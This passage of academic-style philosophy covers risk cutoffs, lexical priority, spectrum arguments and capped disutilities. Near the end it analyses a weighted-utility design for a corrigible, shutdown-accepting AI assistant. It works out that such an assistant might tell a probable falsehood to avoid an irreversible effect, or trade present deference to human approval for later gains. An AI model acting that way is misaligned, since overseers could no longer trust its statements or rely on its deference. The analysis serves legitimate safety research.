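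Smith interprets lists as meaning that headaches matter only once someone has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. With the cutoff, precautions can be appropriate without reducing the risk to zero. On this view, ignoring tiny risks does more than save time, because even a perfect reasoner who treated the drive as a matter of life and death would miss the value of relieving a headache. But Smith makes the cutoff optional, so you may either ignore the risk of a crash or count it and stay at home.

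Lee-Stronach leaves negligible outcomes out of the decision problem from the start, while Smith keeps them in the problem and drops them during the calculation. The difference matters when new evidence makes a negligible outcome more likely, because an agent who has left it out of the problem can't bring it back. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the cutoff is 0.1%, so the agent ignores the third. If the agent then learns that the first won't happen, the probabilities of the other two become 99% and 1%, and the third is well above the cutoff.

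### Where to put the cutoff

Critics doubt that anyone can justify any particular cutoff. Lee-Stronach replies that the cutoff can vary, and that the right one for a given kind of decision is the one that would produce the most expected moral value if people followed it as a rule. The right cutoff depends on the stakes, the quality of the information, the time available and how well people weigh evidence. For example, an official who had to investigate every dubious conspiracy theory would make slower and worse decisions about public safety.

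In the speed limit example, the official can ignore the 0.001 chance that pedestrians will be careless under the higher limit. The expected utility of the higher limit then rises from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), which beats the current limit's (−0.9, −1).

This justification doesn't obviously extend to the pharmacy drive. Lee-Stronach compares possible cutoffs by lists too, with safety first and passenger satisfaction only breaking ties, so a cutoff can be best only if no other would do more for safety. Ignoring far-fetched dangers may save lives by freeing attention for real ones, but someone who already knows the risk of the drive and could stay at home saves nobody by ignoring it. Lee-Stronach also accepts that more capable agents might handle tiny probabilities easily and so have no reason to ignore them. Smith's justification does cover the drive, but it doesn't determine how high the cutoff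 should be.

A fixed cutoff also ignores how bad an outcome is. It would treat a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a million people the same as a 1 in 100 million chance of killing one. Both philosophers therefore let the cutoff depend on what is at stake.

### When small risks add up

Huemer's main objection to thresholds rests on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where the acts interact, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off.

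Suppose two friends have headaches, and each needs a longer drive with a 1.5 in 100 million chance of killing someone. Each risk is below the cutoff of 2 in 100 million, so each drive is permissible on its own. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is almost 3 in 100 million. If we treat the two drives as a single act, this risk is above the cutoff, and the act's expected utility is about (−0.00000003, 0). That ranks below the (0, −2) of leaving both friends with headaches, so making both drives is impermissible.

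In general, if n independent acts each have a probability p of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the original risk of 1 in 100 million per drive, the chances are:

| Number of drives | Expected number of fatal drives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

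A finite penalty doesn't have this problem if each headache counts as much as any other headache, and each death as much as any other death. If the benefit of one drive outweighs its risk, the benefits of 100 million drives outweigh their combined risk.

A defender of cutoffs could apply them to whole sequences of acts, so that the second drive is wrong if you have made the first. Huemer replies with the example of criminal courts. Suppose an absolute rule forbids punishing the innocent, with a cutoff of t. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t, a little over a thousand convictions near that limit can bring the total risk up to t, and a large country holds millions of trials. The rule would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system.

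Counting only the risks each agent personally took leads to other odd results. One jury might need to be 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while another might need to be 99% sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. Members of the same jury could even need different standards of proof, depending on their earlier trials.

### Counting risks person by person

In an earlier version of the objection, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith added a second skier to their avalanche case. Each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the cutoff, so shooting either one alone is permissible, but if both are shot, the chance of killing someone innocent is above the cutoff. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to this version.

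As Lee-Stronach explains their reply, only individuals have rights, so the cutoff applies to each person's risk of being wronged. Neither skier's risk exceeds it, and the two skiers together are not a further person who could complain, so shooting both is permissible. Similarly, if many drives endanger different people, the risks don't add up to a wrong against anyone in particular.

But risks to one person can still accumulate. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a different drug. Each drug's chance of harming the patient is below the cutoff, but the chance that at least one of them will is above it, so each treatment is permissible on its own but the whole course is not. One could try to avoid this by adding a theory of what counts as a single act, but Lee-Stronach thinks this would be ad hoc without independent support, and expects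 similar cases to keep appearing.

Huemer's stronger objection involves choosing victims at random. A soldier can end a just war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Alternatively, a computer can pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. With a cutoff of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

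The same thing can happen with headaches. A device that kills one person, chosen at random from 100 million, gives each of them a 1 in 100 million chance of dying. A cutoff of 2 in 100 million per person would allow someone to use the device to relieve a single headache, even though it is certain to kill someone.

Patrick Hawley proposes eliminating every option that is too likely to break the rule and then choosing among the rest. Lee-Stronach points out that this may leave no options. Suppose a doctor must treat thirty patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well only to drug B. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, and every other combination is riskier, so a cutoff of 95% rules out every option. Lists with a cutoff avoid this problem because they rank the options instead of eliminating them.

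### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney keeps both cutoffs and Huemer's principle by denying that a combination of choices has a value of its own. If each choice is permissible, so is the combination, whatever its total risk. The idea is familiar from deontology, where each choice is assessed by itself. If lying is wrong, for example, I shouldn't lie now even to avoid telling five equally serious lies later.

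Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a marksman good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney argues that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could have shot either skier alone. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice, and its risk is above the cutoff. Whether he may shoot both with one bullet therefore depends on whether he could have shot either skier alone. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive and accepts it as a drawback of his view.

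On this view, 100 million people may each drive to the pharmacy. But if a delivery company can only accept or reject a single contract for 100 million such drives, signing it is one choice with a 63% chance of killing someone, so it is wrong.

Tarsney develops the difficulty in small steps. If it is permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. It seems that one person may also take all thousand risks, either over a lifetime or at once, by pressing a master button that triggers a thousand separate ones. If so, it is hard to see why pressing it would be wrong when there are no separate buttons, or when exactly ten innocent people are certain to die and the agent knows their names. But that conclusion contradicts absolutism. Tarsney thinks the least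 implausible place to stop the argument is between a thousand choices carried out with one press and a single choice with the same effects.

Lee-Stronach traces some of these conflicts to the way people describe their decisions. The chance that pedestrians will be careless on weekdays and the chance that they will be careless at weekends may each be below the cutoff, while the chance that they will be careless at some point in the week is above it. A moral theory has to specify whether the cutoff applies to risks to particular groups or to the chance that anyone will be hurt. Once it does, the official gets only one answer. But the cutoff then depends on a rule for describing outcomes, and such a rule is hard to find.

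### The poisoned pills

Smith shows why with a pile of 100 million identical-looking pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. (The original text says 10 million, but its probability of 0.00000001 per pill requires 100 million.) You can give a friend with a headache a random pill or no treatment. With a cutoff of 2 in 100 million, you ignore the 1 in 100 million chance of poisoning your friend, so you may give the pill.

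Now suppose ten of the 100 million pills are poisoned. If "your friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 10 in 100 million. This is above the cutoff, so you may not hand over a pill. But if each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of only 1 in 100 million, which is below the cutoff. You then ignore all ten outcomes, so you may hand over a pill.

One possible rule groups outcomes that have the same utility. The ten poisonings then form one outcome, and handing over a pill is wrong. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. The outcomes now have different utilities, so the rule treats them separately, and each falls below the cutoff and is ignored. Making the poison more dangerous has therefore made it permissible to hand over a pill.

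Another rule is to describe outcomes as finely as possible, since a finer description leaves out less information. Each painkiller must then be a separate outcome too. Each of the 100 million pills has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so every outcome is ignored. The remaining probability is zero, so rescaling would mean dividing by zero, and the expected utility of handing over a pill is undefined. Smith notes that if possibilities can always be divided further, any act can be described so that every outcome falls below a fixed cutoff.

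Lee-Stronach avoids this collapse with a cutoff based on relative odds. We ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than the act's most likely outcome, for example less than 1/99 as likely. The most likely outcome always remains, so the expected utility is always defined. But the expected utility still depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we treat the ten poisoned pills as one outcome and split each painkiller outcome into ten, one for each of ten equally likely seconds in which your friend might swallow it. Each of these outcomes is only a hundredth as likely as poisoning, so we ignore them all and treat poisoning as certain.

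| Description of the outcomes | Expected utility, fixed cutoff | Expected utility, odds cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All poisoned pills together, all painkillers together | (−0.0000001, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Each poisoned pill separately, all painkillers together | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Every pill separately | Undefined | (−0.0000001, 0) |
| All poisoned pills together, each painkiller divided into ten | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

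The expected utility without a cutoff is (−0.0000001, 0) however the outcomes are described, but dividing the outcomes further can always change the result under an odds cutoff. Smith shows that for any outcome with a positive probability, some description causes the cutoff to exclude every other outcome.

### Risk as a need for explanation

Smith concludes that probability is the wrong measure for deciding which risks are negligible. Dividing an outcome divides its probability among the parts, so small enough parts are always improbable. Suppose someone spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection and has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any particular second averages about 1 in 4,500. Anyone who ignored risks that small would ignore the risk in every second, and therefore the whole 80% risk.

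The alternative is to ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, where an outcome is more abnormal the more explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. But catching the disease in the first second needs no more explanation than catching it at some point during the hour.

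Each proposition gets a degree of abnormality, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. The degrees follow three rules:

- A proposition that must be true has degree 0.
- An impossible proposition has an infinite degree.
- "X or Y" has the degree of X or the degree of Y, whichever is lower, because explaining either is enough to explain why one of them happened.

The degree of outcome O given act A is ab(O | A) = ab(O and A) − ab(A), which is the extra explanation O needs once A has happened. The agent drops outcomes with degrees above the cutoff, rescales the probabilities of the rest and compares lists as before. If a fatal crash has degree 3 and the cutoff is 2, driving has an expected utility of (0, 0) and is permissible.

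The third rule prevents the collapse. Given that you perform an act, one of its outcomes must happen, so "one outcome or another" has degree 0. However finely we divide the outcomes, at least one of them must then also have degree 0, and no cutoff can remove it.

Dividing an outcome can still make a difference if some of its parts are more abnormal than others. "The driver gets home late" may have degree 0, while "the driver gets home late because a wheel fell off" has degree 3 and drops out. But Smith proves that further division eventually stops making a difference. Once every outcome contains only possibilities of the same degree, any further parts also have that degree, so the rule keeps or drops them together. The expected utilities then stay the same, as long as the utilities of the parts average out to the utility of the whole.

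### A lottery with one fatal ticket

Suppose your friend can draw a ticket from a fair lottery with a billion tickets. One ticket kills whoever draws it, and each of the others comes with a painkiller. Some ticket has to be drawn, and drawing any one ticket needs no more explanation than drawing any other. By the third rule, every ticket has degree 0, including the fatal one, so no cutoff can exclude it. The draw has an expected utility of (−0.000000001, 0), which ranks below the headache. Smith accepts the same verdict for a random choice from a billion pills, one of which is poisoned.

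But the pharmacy drive is permissible, even though it is ten times as likely to kill someone. If your options are to drive, to let your friend draw a ticket, or to do nothing, the theory ranks driving first and the draw last, which is odd for a view that gives preventing deaths priority over everything else.

Smith uses the same distinction to answer the argument for continuity that uses the $10 bill across the street. On the abnormality view, people who cross for the bill can consistently refuse to gamble their lives for the same sum, because death is one of the normal results of the gamble, whereas being run over on a quiet street would need an explanation.

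The third rule also affects the problem of accumulating risks. If a fatal crash on any one drive has degree 3, so does "a fatal crash on at least one of 100 million drives", because an "or" statement takes the lowest degree among its parts. With a fixed cutoff of 2, the drives are permissible together as well as separately, as Huemer's principle requires, but the theory then ignores a 63% chance of at least one fatal crash. Courts are also permissible if punishing an innocent person on strong evidence would always need an explanation.

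Smith is troubled that an outcome can be probable and still count as negligible. One suggestion is to use a stricter cutoff when the stakes are high. If the cutoff were stricter for the 100 million drives than for a single drive, the 63% risk would no longer be ignored. But each drive would then be permissible while all of them together would not, which brings back the original problem.

Alternatively, 100 million drives without a death might count as abnormal. In that case, "a fatal crash on at least one drive" has degree 0, and so does a fatal crash on some particular drive. If the drives are all alike, a fatal crash on any of them has degree 0, and you are not allowed to drive to the pharmacy after all. A fixed cutoff either excludes both the risk of one drive and the risk of 100 million drives, or it excludes neither.

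### The axioms a cutoff breaks

If the description of the outcomes is fixed, each act has a single expected list unless the probabilities of all its outcomes fall below the cutoff. The ranking is therefore transitive, and it is complete except for acts without a list. A cutoff avoids the circular rankings that can result from treating nearly equal risks as ties, because it is applied to each act separately.

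Independence fails. A death is worse than a headache, but with a cutoff based on probability, a 1 in 100 million chance of a death and a 1 in 100 million chance of a headache both have an expected utility of (0, 0). Mixing each outcome with the same large chance of no violations therefore produces two equally good gambles.

Independence also fails when the cutoff is based on abnormality, because of the rescaling. Driving ranks above staying at home. Suppose we mix each option with a certain death by tossing a fair coin, so that you carry out the original option on heads and someone dies on tails. If the original option is staying at home, the chance of a death is exactly 0.5. If it is driving, the crash has a probability of 0.000000005 and is ignored. Rescaling then divides the other probabilities by 0.999999995, which raises the chance of a death to about 0.5000000025. The mixture with driving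 therefore ranks lower, although independence requires it to rank higher. Leaving out the rescaling would avoid this, but the ranking would then depend on the arbitrary choice of which outcome has a utility of zero.

Lists violate continuity with or without a cutoff, but a cutoff based on probability violates it even when penalties are finite. Suppose a death is as bad as a billion headaches, and we ignore any risk below 2 in 100 million. A 2 in 100 million risk of a death is as bad as 20 headaches, and any smaller risk counts as zero. So no gamble between no violations and a death is exactly as bad as one headache, as continuity requires some gamble to be.

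A cutoff can also violate dominance. Suppose the doctor in Smith's example has a fourth drug that is as effective as the others and carries no risk. With a cutoff of 2 in 100 million, the fourth drug ties with the one that kills one patient in 100 million, so the doctor may choose either. Using the original probabilities to break ties would solve this particular problem.

Basing the cutoff on abnormality also conflicts with the assumption behind all four axioms that only an act's possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. Driving to the pharmacy and choosing a pill at random from 100 million, one of which is poisoned, both have a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a death and otherwise lead to no violations, so they are the same lottery. But with this cutoff, the drive ranks above a headache and the pill ranks below it.

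## Whether many small wrongs can add up to a grave one

The objections from risk do not settle whether a death is worse than any number of headaches when every outcome is certain. The main reason to doubt that it is worse is the spectrum argument, which links the two harms by a series of small steps.

### From a death to a headache

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets the argument out for pains that differ in intensity and duration. For harms that differ in severity and number of victims, it goes as follows:

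1. There is a finite series of harms, starting with a death and ending with a mild headache, in which each harm is only slightly less bad than the one before.
2. For any harm in the series and any number n, there is some larger number m such that m cases of the next harm are worse than n cases of this one. Pummer calls this premise Tradeoffs.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.
4. So some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

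If ten times as many victims always make up for a slight drop in severity, a twenty-step series that starts with one victim ends with 10²⁰ headaches, more than ten billion for every person alive. Lexical priority implies that no finite number of headaches can outweigh a grave wrong, so even a number this absurd would be a counterexample.

The steps in severity must not keep shrinking. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, and also Erik Carlson, pointed out that even if each harm has a milder harm that is worse in large enough numbers, a series that starts with a death may never reach a headache. If a death has a severity of 100 and a headache 1, the milder harms might have severities of 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, and never get below 50. Pummer therefore fixes the size of a "slight" difference for the whole series.

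The series can include death, even though death isn't just a very intense pain. One can shorten a life by fifty years, by forty-nine, and so on down to a minute, and many people would give up a minute of life to avoid a day-long headache. It is also unclear when shortening a life counts as killing. In an example from *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022), rescuers who drop heavy equipment on an injured man have killed him if he dies a minute later, but not if the injury brings his eventual death forward by a few milliseconds.

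Norcross, John Broome and Huemer argue that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, which weakens the main reason for resisting the conclusion. Voorhoeve instead distrusts the intuitions behind Tradeoffs.

### Severity classes

Anyone who believes in lexical priority and wants a complete, transitive ranking has to say that Tradeoffs fails somewhere in the series. One way to describe the failure is to sort harms into severity classes, where two harms belong to the same class if enough cases of each are worse than one case of the other.

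If every case of a harm counts the same, the boundaries between these classes must be sharp. Suppose ten cases of X are worse than one of Y, and ten cases of Y are worse than one of Z. Then a hundred cases of X are worse than one of Z. So if every harm in the series shared a class with its neighbour, the headache would share a class with the death. Someone who denies that the headache and the death share a class must draw a boundary between two neighbours and give each class its own entry in a list of utilities.

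Suppose the boundary falls between losing 61 minutes of life and losing 60. One person losing 61 minutes is then worse than everyone on earth losing 60 each. Pummer calls this a fanaticism about slight differences. The same problem arises if the boundary falls between harms that people recover from and harms that they don't, which might seem more natural. Recovery can be partial, and it can take anywhere from a day to nearly a lifetime, so the series crosses that boundary in small steps too.

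Uncertainty can make the boundary less abrupt. Suppose an injury has a probability q of causing permanent damage, which belongs to the higher class. Its utility is (−q, −y), where y measures the temporary pain, and q can shrink gradually along the series. The break comes only where q reaches zero. But a real headache has some tiny chance of causing a death, for example by distracting a driver. If that chance is one in a trillion, a trillion headaches are worse than a death even when we rank by lists, because they cause one death on average as well as a great deal of pain. Lexical priority therefore makes a death worse than any number of headaches only if the headaches are certain to have no further effects.

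### Vague boundaries

The break may not lie at any particular step. Suppose a series of ten harms runs from death to a headache, and nine rankings by lists each have their break at a different step. One outcome counts as worse than another only if all nine rankings agree. They all agree that a death is worse than any number of headaches. But at each step, eight rankings say that enough cases of the milder harm are worse, and the ranking whose break is at that step disagrees, so neither outcome counts as worse and Tradeoffs fails at every step.

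Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give a related diagnosis of Parfit's argument, which uses a series of populations to conclude that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. They argue that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and that "almost better", unlike "better", isn't transitive. They compare this to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

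This reply gives up completeness and requires very large gaps in the ranking. In the example, a trillion or more cases of the second harm in the series are still incomparable with one death. Pummer finds this only slightly less implausible than a sharp break. Lee-Stronach adds that a theory with such gaps gives little guidance when the competing harms are similar.

Many philosophers suspect the argument is just a sorites, like the ancient puzzle which concludes that a person with a single hair isn't bald, because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Pummer describes a two-dimensional version. If we repeatedly add hair but confine it to a slightly smaller area each time, we end up with a head that supposedly isn't bald, even though it is bare except for one extremely dense ponytail.

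Such arguments must go wrong somewhere, but their resemblance to the argument about headaches doesn't show that Tradeoffs is the claim to reject. Nobody who understands the word "bald" could accept the conclusion about the ponytail, whereas many people who understand the word "worse" accept that enough headaches are worse than a death.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin argues that the spectrum argument gives us strong reason to doubt transitivity, though he stops short of rejecting it. Rejecting transitivity would be drastic for expected utility theory. Real numbers, lists, ordinals and hyperreals are all ordered, so any ranking that follows their order is transitive.

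Pummer argues that giving up transitivity wouldn't rescue lexical priority. Suppose we compare every outcome with two deaths, starting with three deaths, which are worse. If enough extra victims can make up for a slight drop in severity when we compare two neighbouring harms directly, they should also be able to do so when we compare each harm with two deaths. So enough cases of a harm slightly less severe than death are worse than two deaths, as are enough cases of the next harm down, and so on to headaches. This argument doesn't use transitivity. Anyone who rejects it has to say that extra victims make up for the drop in direct comparisons but not in comparisons with two deaths.

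Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, constructs series that mix good and bad experiences. In these cases, opponents of transitivity have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel considers impossible.

### A cap on the total

The alternative that keeps real-valued utilities is a cap on the total, which *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* uses to defend absolutism. For example, let a death have a disutility of 1, and let n headaches have a disutility of

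c(1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ),

where c is the cap, a positive number no greater than 1. The first headache has a disutility of c/1,000,000, and each later one counts for 0.999999 times as much as the one before. Each further death adds another 1.

The table shows the risk of a death that is exactly as bad as a given number of headaches:

| Headaches | Equivalent risk, c = 1 | Equivalent risk, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
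| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 million | About 63% | About 0.063% |
| 10 million | About 99.995% | About 0.099995% |
| Any finite number | Below 100% | Below 0.1% |

With c = 1, a certain death is worse than any number of headaches, but a 50% risk of a death is better than a million headaches. Preventing about 693,000 headaches would be enough to justify that risk, and preventing 4.6 million would justify a 99% risk. With c = 0.001, preventing any number of headaches would not justify a risk above 0.1%. The cap c is therefore the highest tolerable risk, as in Huemer's Risk Threshold View.

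All four axioms hold, because the ranking follows expected utility with real-valued utilities. An endless series of headaches has a disutility of exactly c, so with c = 0.001 it is a thousandth as bad as a death. The drive to the pharmacy, with its 1 in 100 million risk, is wrong if it relieves one headache but permissible if it relieves eleven. (Ten fall just short, because each counts for slightly less than the one before.)

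A cap also makes the break in the spectrum less abrupt, because lexical priority can emerge over several steps. Suppose n cases of a harm have a total disutility of C(1 − ½ⁿ), and the cap C falls by 10% at each step of the series. One case of any harm then has a disutility of C/2, and two cases of the next harm are always worse. After seven steps, though, the cap has fallen to 48% of the original, so one case of the original harm is worse than any number of cases of the harm seven steps down. Tradeoffs still fails, because it applies to every number of victims, and four cases of any harm in this series are worse than any number of cases of the next. Pummer regards this too as an implausible sensitivity to slight differences.

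### What another headache costs

In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) grant that capped values seem more promising than infinite ones but argue that capping causes "myriad problems". The most basic is that the badness of one headache depends on how many others occur. After ten million headaches, one more counts for about 1/22,000 as much as the first did, although it hurts just as much. If all the headaches happen at once, nothing determines whose counts as the first.

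Pummer reports an example by Caspar Hare that shows how this affects gambles. Hare's example involves a candy bar and years of pain, but we can adapt it to headaches with c = 0.001. Suppose a coin toss will cause one headache if it lands heads and 50 million if it lands tails. Someone offers to remove the single headache, but tails would then cause 500 million. The extra 450 million headaches have a disutility of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, far less than the 10⁻⁹ of the single headache. Since heads and tails are equally likely, you ought to accept.

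Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every transitive theory of risky choice has one of two defects. It is either timid, passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or reckless, giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Capping the total badness of headaches makes a theory timid about them, while counting every headache equally makes it reckless.

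The theorist must also decide which headaches to count together. Lee-Stronach describes a donor who can spend $1,000 on curing headaches or on mosquito nets that are usually defective and have a 1% chance of saving a life. The donor chooses the headaches and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the total, curing more has little value, and the donor ought to buy nets. If they don't count, the donor ought to cure headaches again.

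If the count restarts with each choice, the value of an act depends on how one divides it. With c = 0.001, causing ten million headaches in one act has a disutility of just under 0.001. But causing them in ten separate acts of a million each has a total disutility of about 0.0063, and 1,582 such acts have a greater total disutility than one death. Never restarting the count is no better, because after a billion headaches, which humanity must have passed long ago, another one counts for less than 10⁻⁴³⁰ times as much as the first.

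Lee-Stronach's tentative solution builds on Voorhoeve's view that we should disregard a person's claim to help if it is far weaker than a claim it competes with. The total badness of headaches is then capped only when they compete with something like a life, and headaches are counted together for as long as they compete with the same person's claim. This explains why the headaches of ancient history don't matter today, but it makes values depend on the options available.

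Suppose you can save one life, cure a thousand migraines or cure ten billion headaches. Assume that curing the migraines is better than saving the life, and that curing the headaches would be better than curing the migraines if no life were at stake. When saving the life is an option, the value of curing the headaches is capped below the value of saving the life, so you ought to cure the migraines. Without that option, the cap doesn't apply, so you ought to cure the headaches. Each set of options has a coherent ranking, but no single utility function represents both rankings.

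### Barrington's separability theorem

Barrington proves that lexical priority conflicts with a principle called separability, given some modest assumptions. The assumptions are transitivity, the weaker form of continuity and the following principle:

- Weak agglomeration: if each part of a plan is better than its alternative, whatever happens in the other parts, then the whole plan is better than all the alternatives together.

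Separability means that when we compare two outcomes, we can ignore anyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both. A couple deciding whether to have a child, for instance, don't need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Barrington's own examples include populations on distant planets and viewers of a football match. Another version has many towns, each with an official who must either cause a million headaches or take a risk p of causing one death.

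1. By continuity, the risk is better than the headaches if p is small enough. Suppose one in a million is small enough. By separability, the risk is then better in each town whatever happens in the others. By weak agglomeration, taking the risk in every town is better than causing the headaches in every town.
2. With ten million towns, the risks cause ten deaths on average, and the chance of at least two is about 99.95%. Two deaths are worse than one. So by continuity, if there are enough towns, taking all the risks is worse than causing one death for certain.
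3. By transitivity, causing a million headaches in every town is worse than causing one death.

This reaches the conclusion of the D/h argument without assigning any numbers. Defending lexical priority requires rejecting one of the assumptions.

Lists violate continuity, so they can require someone to accept or refuse a gamble before hearing the odds, which Barrington thinks is crazy. The complaint is fair, but it is the same as the one about the pharmacy drive, so it adds no new problem for anyone who has already accepted that result.

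Capped penalties violate separability, because the right choice in one town can depend on headaches in towns that the choice doesn't affect. With c = 0.001, a million headaches in one town have a disutility of about 0.00063, which is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of a death. But if seven other towns have already chosen headaches, another million adds only about 0.0000006, which is better than the risk.

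Risk cutoffs reject weak agglomeration because they let each official ignore a small risk even when the combined risk across all the towns is far too large to ignore. Barrington considers this approach the best hope of keeping both lexical priority and separability but argues that it leads to worse results. Suppose great lives have priority over mediocre ones and the cutoff is one in a million. The first option has a one-in-a-million chance of producing ten billion great lives and a slightly smaller chance of producing ten billion hellish lives, and otherwise produces nothing. The second guarantees ten billion lives that are at least mediocre, with the same slightly smaller chance that they will be heavenly. The chances of hellish and heavenly lives are just below the cutoff, so the theory ignores them and ranks the first option higher.

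### Large finite weights

When the lower value has a limit, a large enough finite weight on grave violations can approximate lexical priority. Suppose the lower value always lies between 0 and B, so that no choice can gain more than B. If a grave violation has weight W, an extra risk p of committing one lowers expected utility by pW. For an agent to refuse every extra risk above p, whatever the gain, W must be at least B/p. In the case of the capped headaches, a cap of 0.001 and a weight of 1 on a death give p = 0.001. If the lower value can range from −B to B, the largest possible gain is 2B, so the required weight doubles.

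More ranks require much larger weights, because each weight has to dominate everything below it. With five ranks, each ranging from −1 to 1, and p = 1 in a million, the top weight has to be about 10²⁵ times the bottom one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the lowest rank when the five terms are added.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights in a design for an AI assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant has five utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. Nayebi calls the combined utility lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅. Usefulness lies between −B and B, and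 the other utilities lie between −1 and 1. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅,

where |c_min| is the size of the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect. The last condition has the form B/p, with the smallest penalty in place of the smallest risk.

If B = 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.01, then weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy every condition. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an assistant with suitable weights always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. It can do all of these at once, so the weighted sum and a true lexicographic ranking lead to the same behaviour.

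They would differ if the aims conflicted. With these weights, a lie lowers total utility by 404, because U₃ falls from 1 to −1, and the worst irreversible effect lowers total utility by 201. If the assistant could avoid that effect only by making a statement with a 49% chance of being false, it would make the statement, because the expected loss is about 198. A list with truthfulness ahead of reversibility would forbid this. Usefulness can also outweigh small risks. To make the assistant refuse every risk above one in a million of even the smallest irreversible effect, α₄ would have to be more than 200 million times α₅, but here it is only 200 times α₅.

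Weights this close to the minimum also leave little room for error. Nayebi shows that if the assistant's learned utilities or its planning are imperfect, its chance of failing is at most Cε, where ε measures the errors and C depends on the margin by which the weights satisfy the conditions. In this example C is about 101, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01.

Over several rounds, increasing the weights may not help. Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the one before. If α₁ is raised by 1, the assistant loses 2 more by failing to wait now, but it can also gain up to 2γ/(1 − γ) more in later rounds. This maximum is at least 2 when γ is ½ or more, and 18 when γ is 0.9. Nayebi's remedy is to clip the rewards, which limits how much later rounds can contribute. Replacing the weights with a list wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant would still be trading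 one failure to wait against later failures of the same rank.

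## Priority rules in sequences of decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly has to weigh what each choice does to later ones. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of reaching each other state after an action, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies what to do in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

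r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Lists of rewards

Shakerinava and colleagues ask what rewards look like when someone ranks whole sequences of events and may violate continuity. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence and add an axiom, Memorylessness. It requires that putting the same event before each of two possible futures never changes which future is better, unless the event is terminal, meaning that it makes all later events irrelevant.

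They state that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it can be represented by lists of utilities with

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where τ is the rest of the sequence and r(e) is a list of rewards, one for each rank. The discount factor has become a triangular matrix Γ(e), which is zero if e is terminal. With two ranks, it turns a future worth (x, y) into (ax, dx + cy), where a and c are positive. Future deaths can therefore affect the second entry, but future headaches can never affect the first. These are the same changes that leave any ranking by lists unaltered. Memorylessness brings them in because it requires the ranking of futures to be the same after e as before it.

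Like their version of Hausner's theorem, this one leaves out rankings that need infinitely long lists.

Adding the Safety First axiom, which makes one unsafe outcome infinitely bad, gives a more specific formula. An unsafe event ends the sequence with utility (−1, 0). For a safe event that doesn't end it,

u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)),

where r(e) and γ(e) are now ordinary numbers. The first entry has no discount, so an unsafe event a thousand steps away is as bad as one now. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. A reward earned today counts only if no unsafe event follows, because all unsafe sequences are equally bad.

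### Four steps

In the illustration, an agent has four steps. Each time it leaves a green, red or blue state, an unsafe event occurs with probability 0.1. Grey states are safe and give rewards, which are higher on the right.

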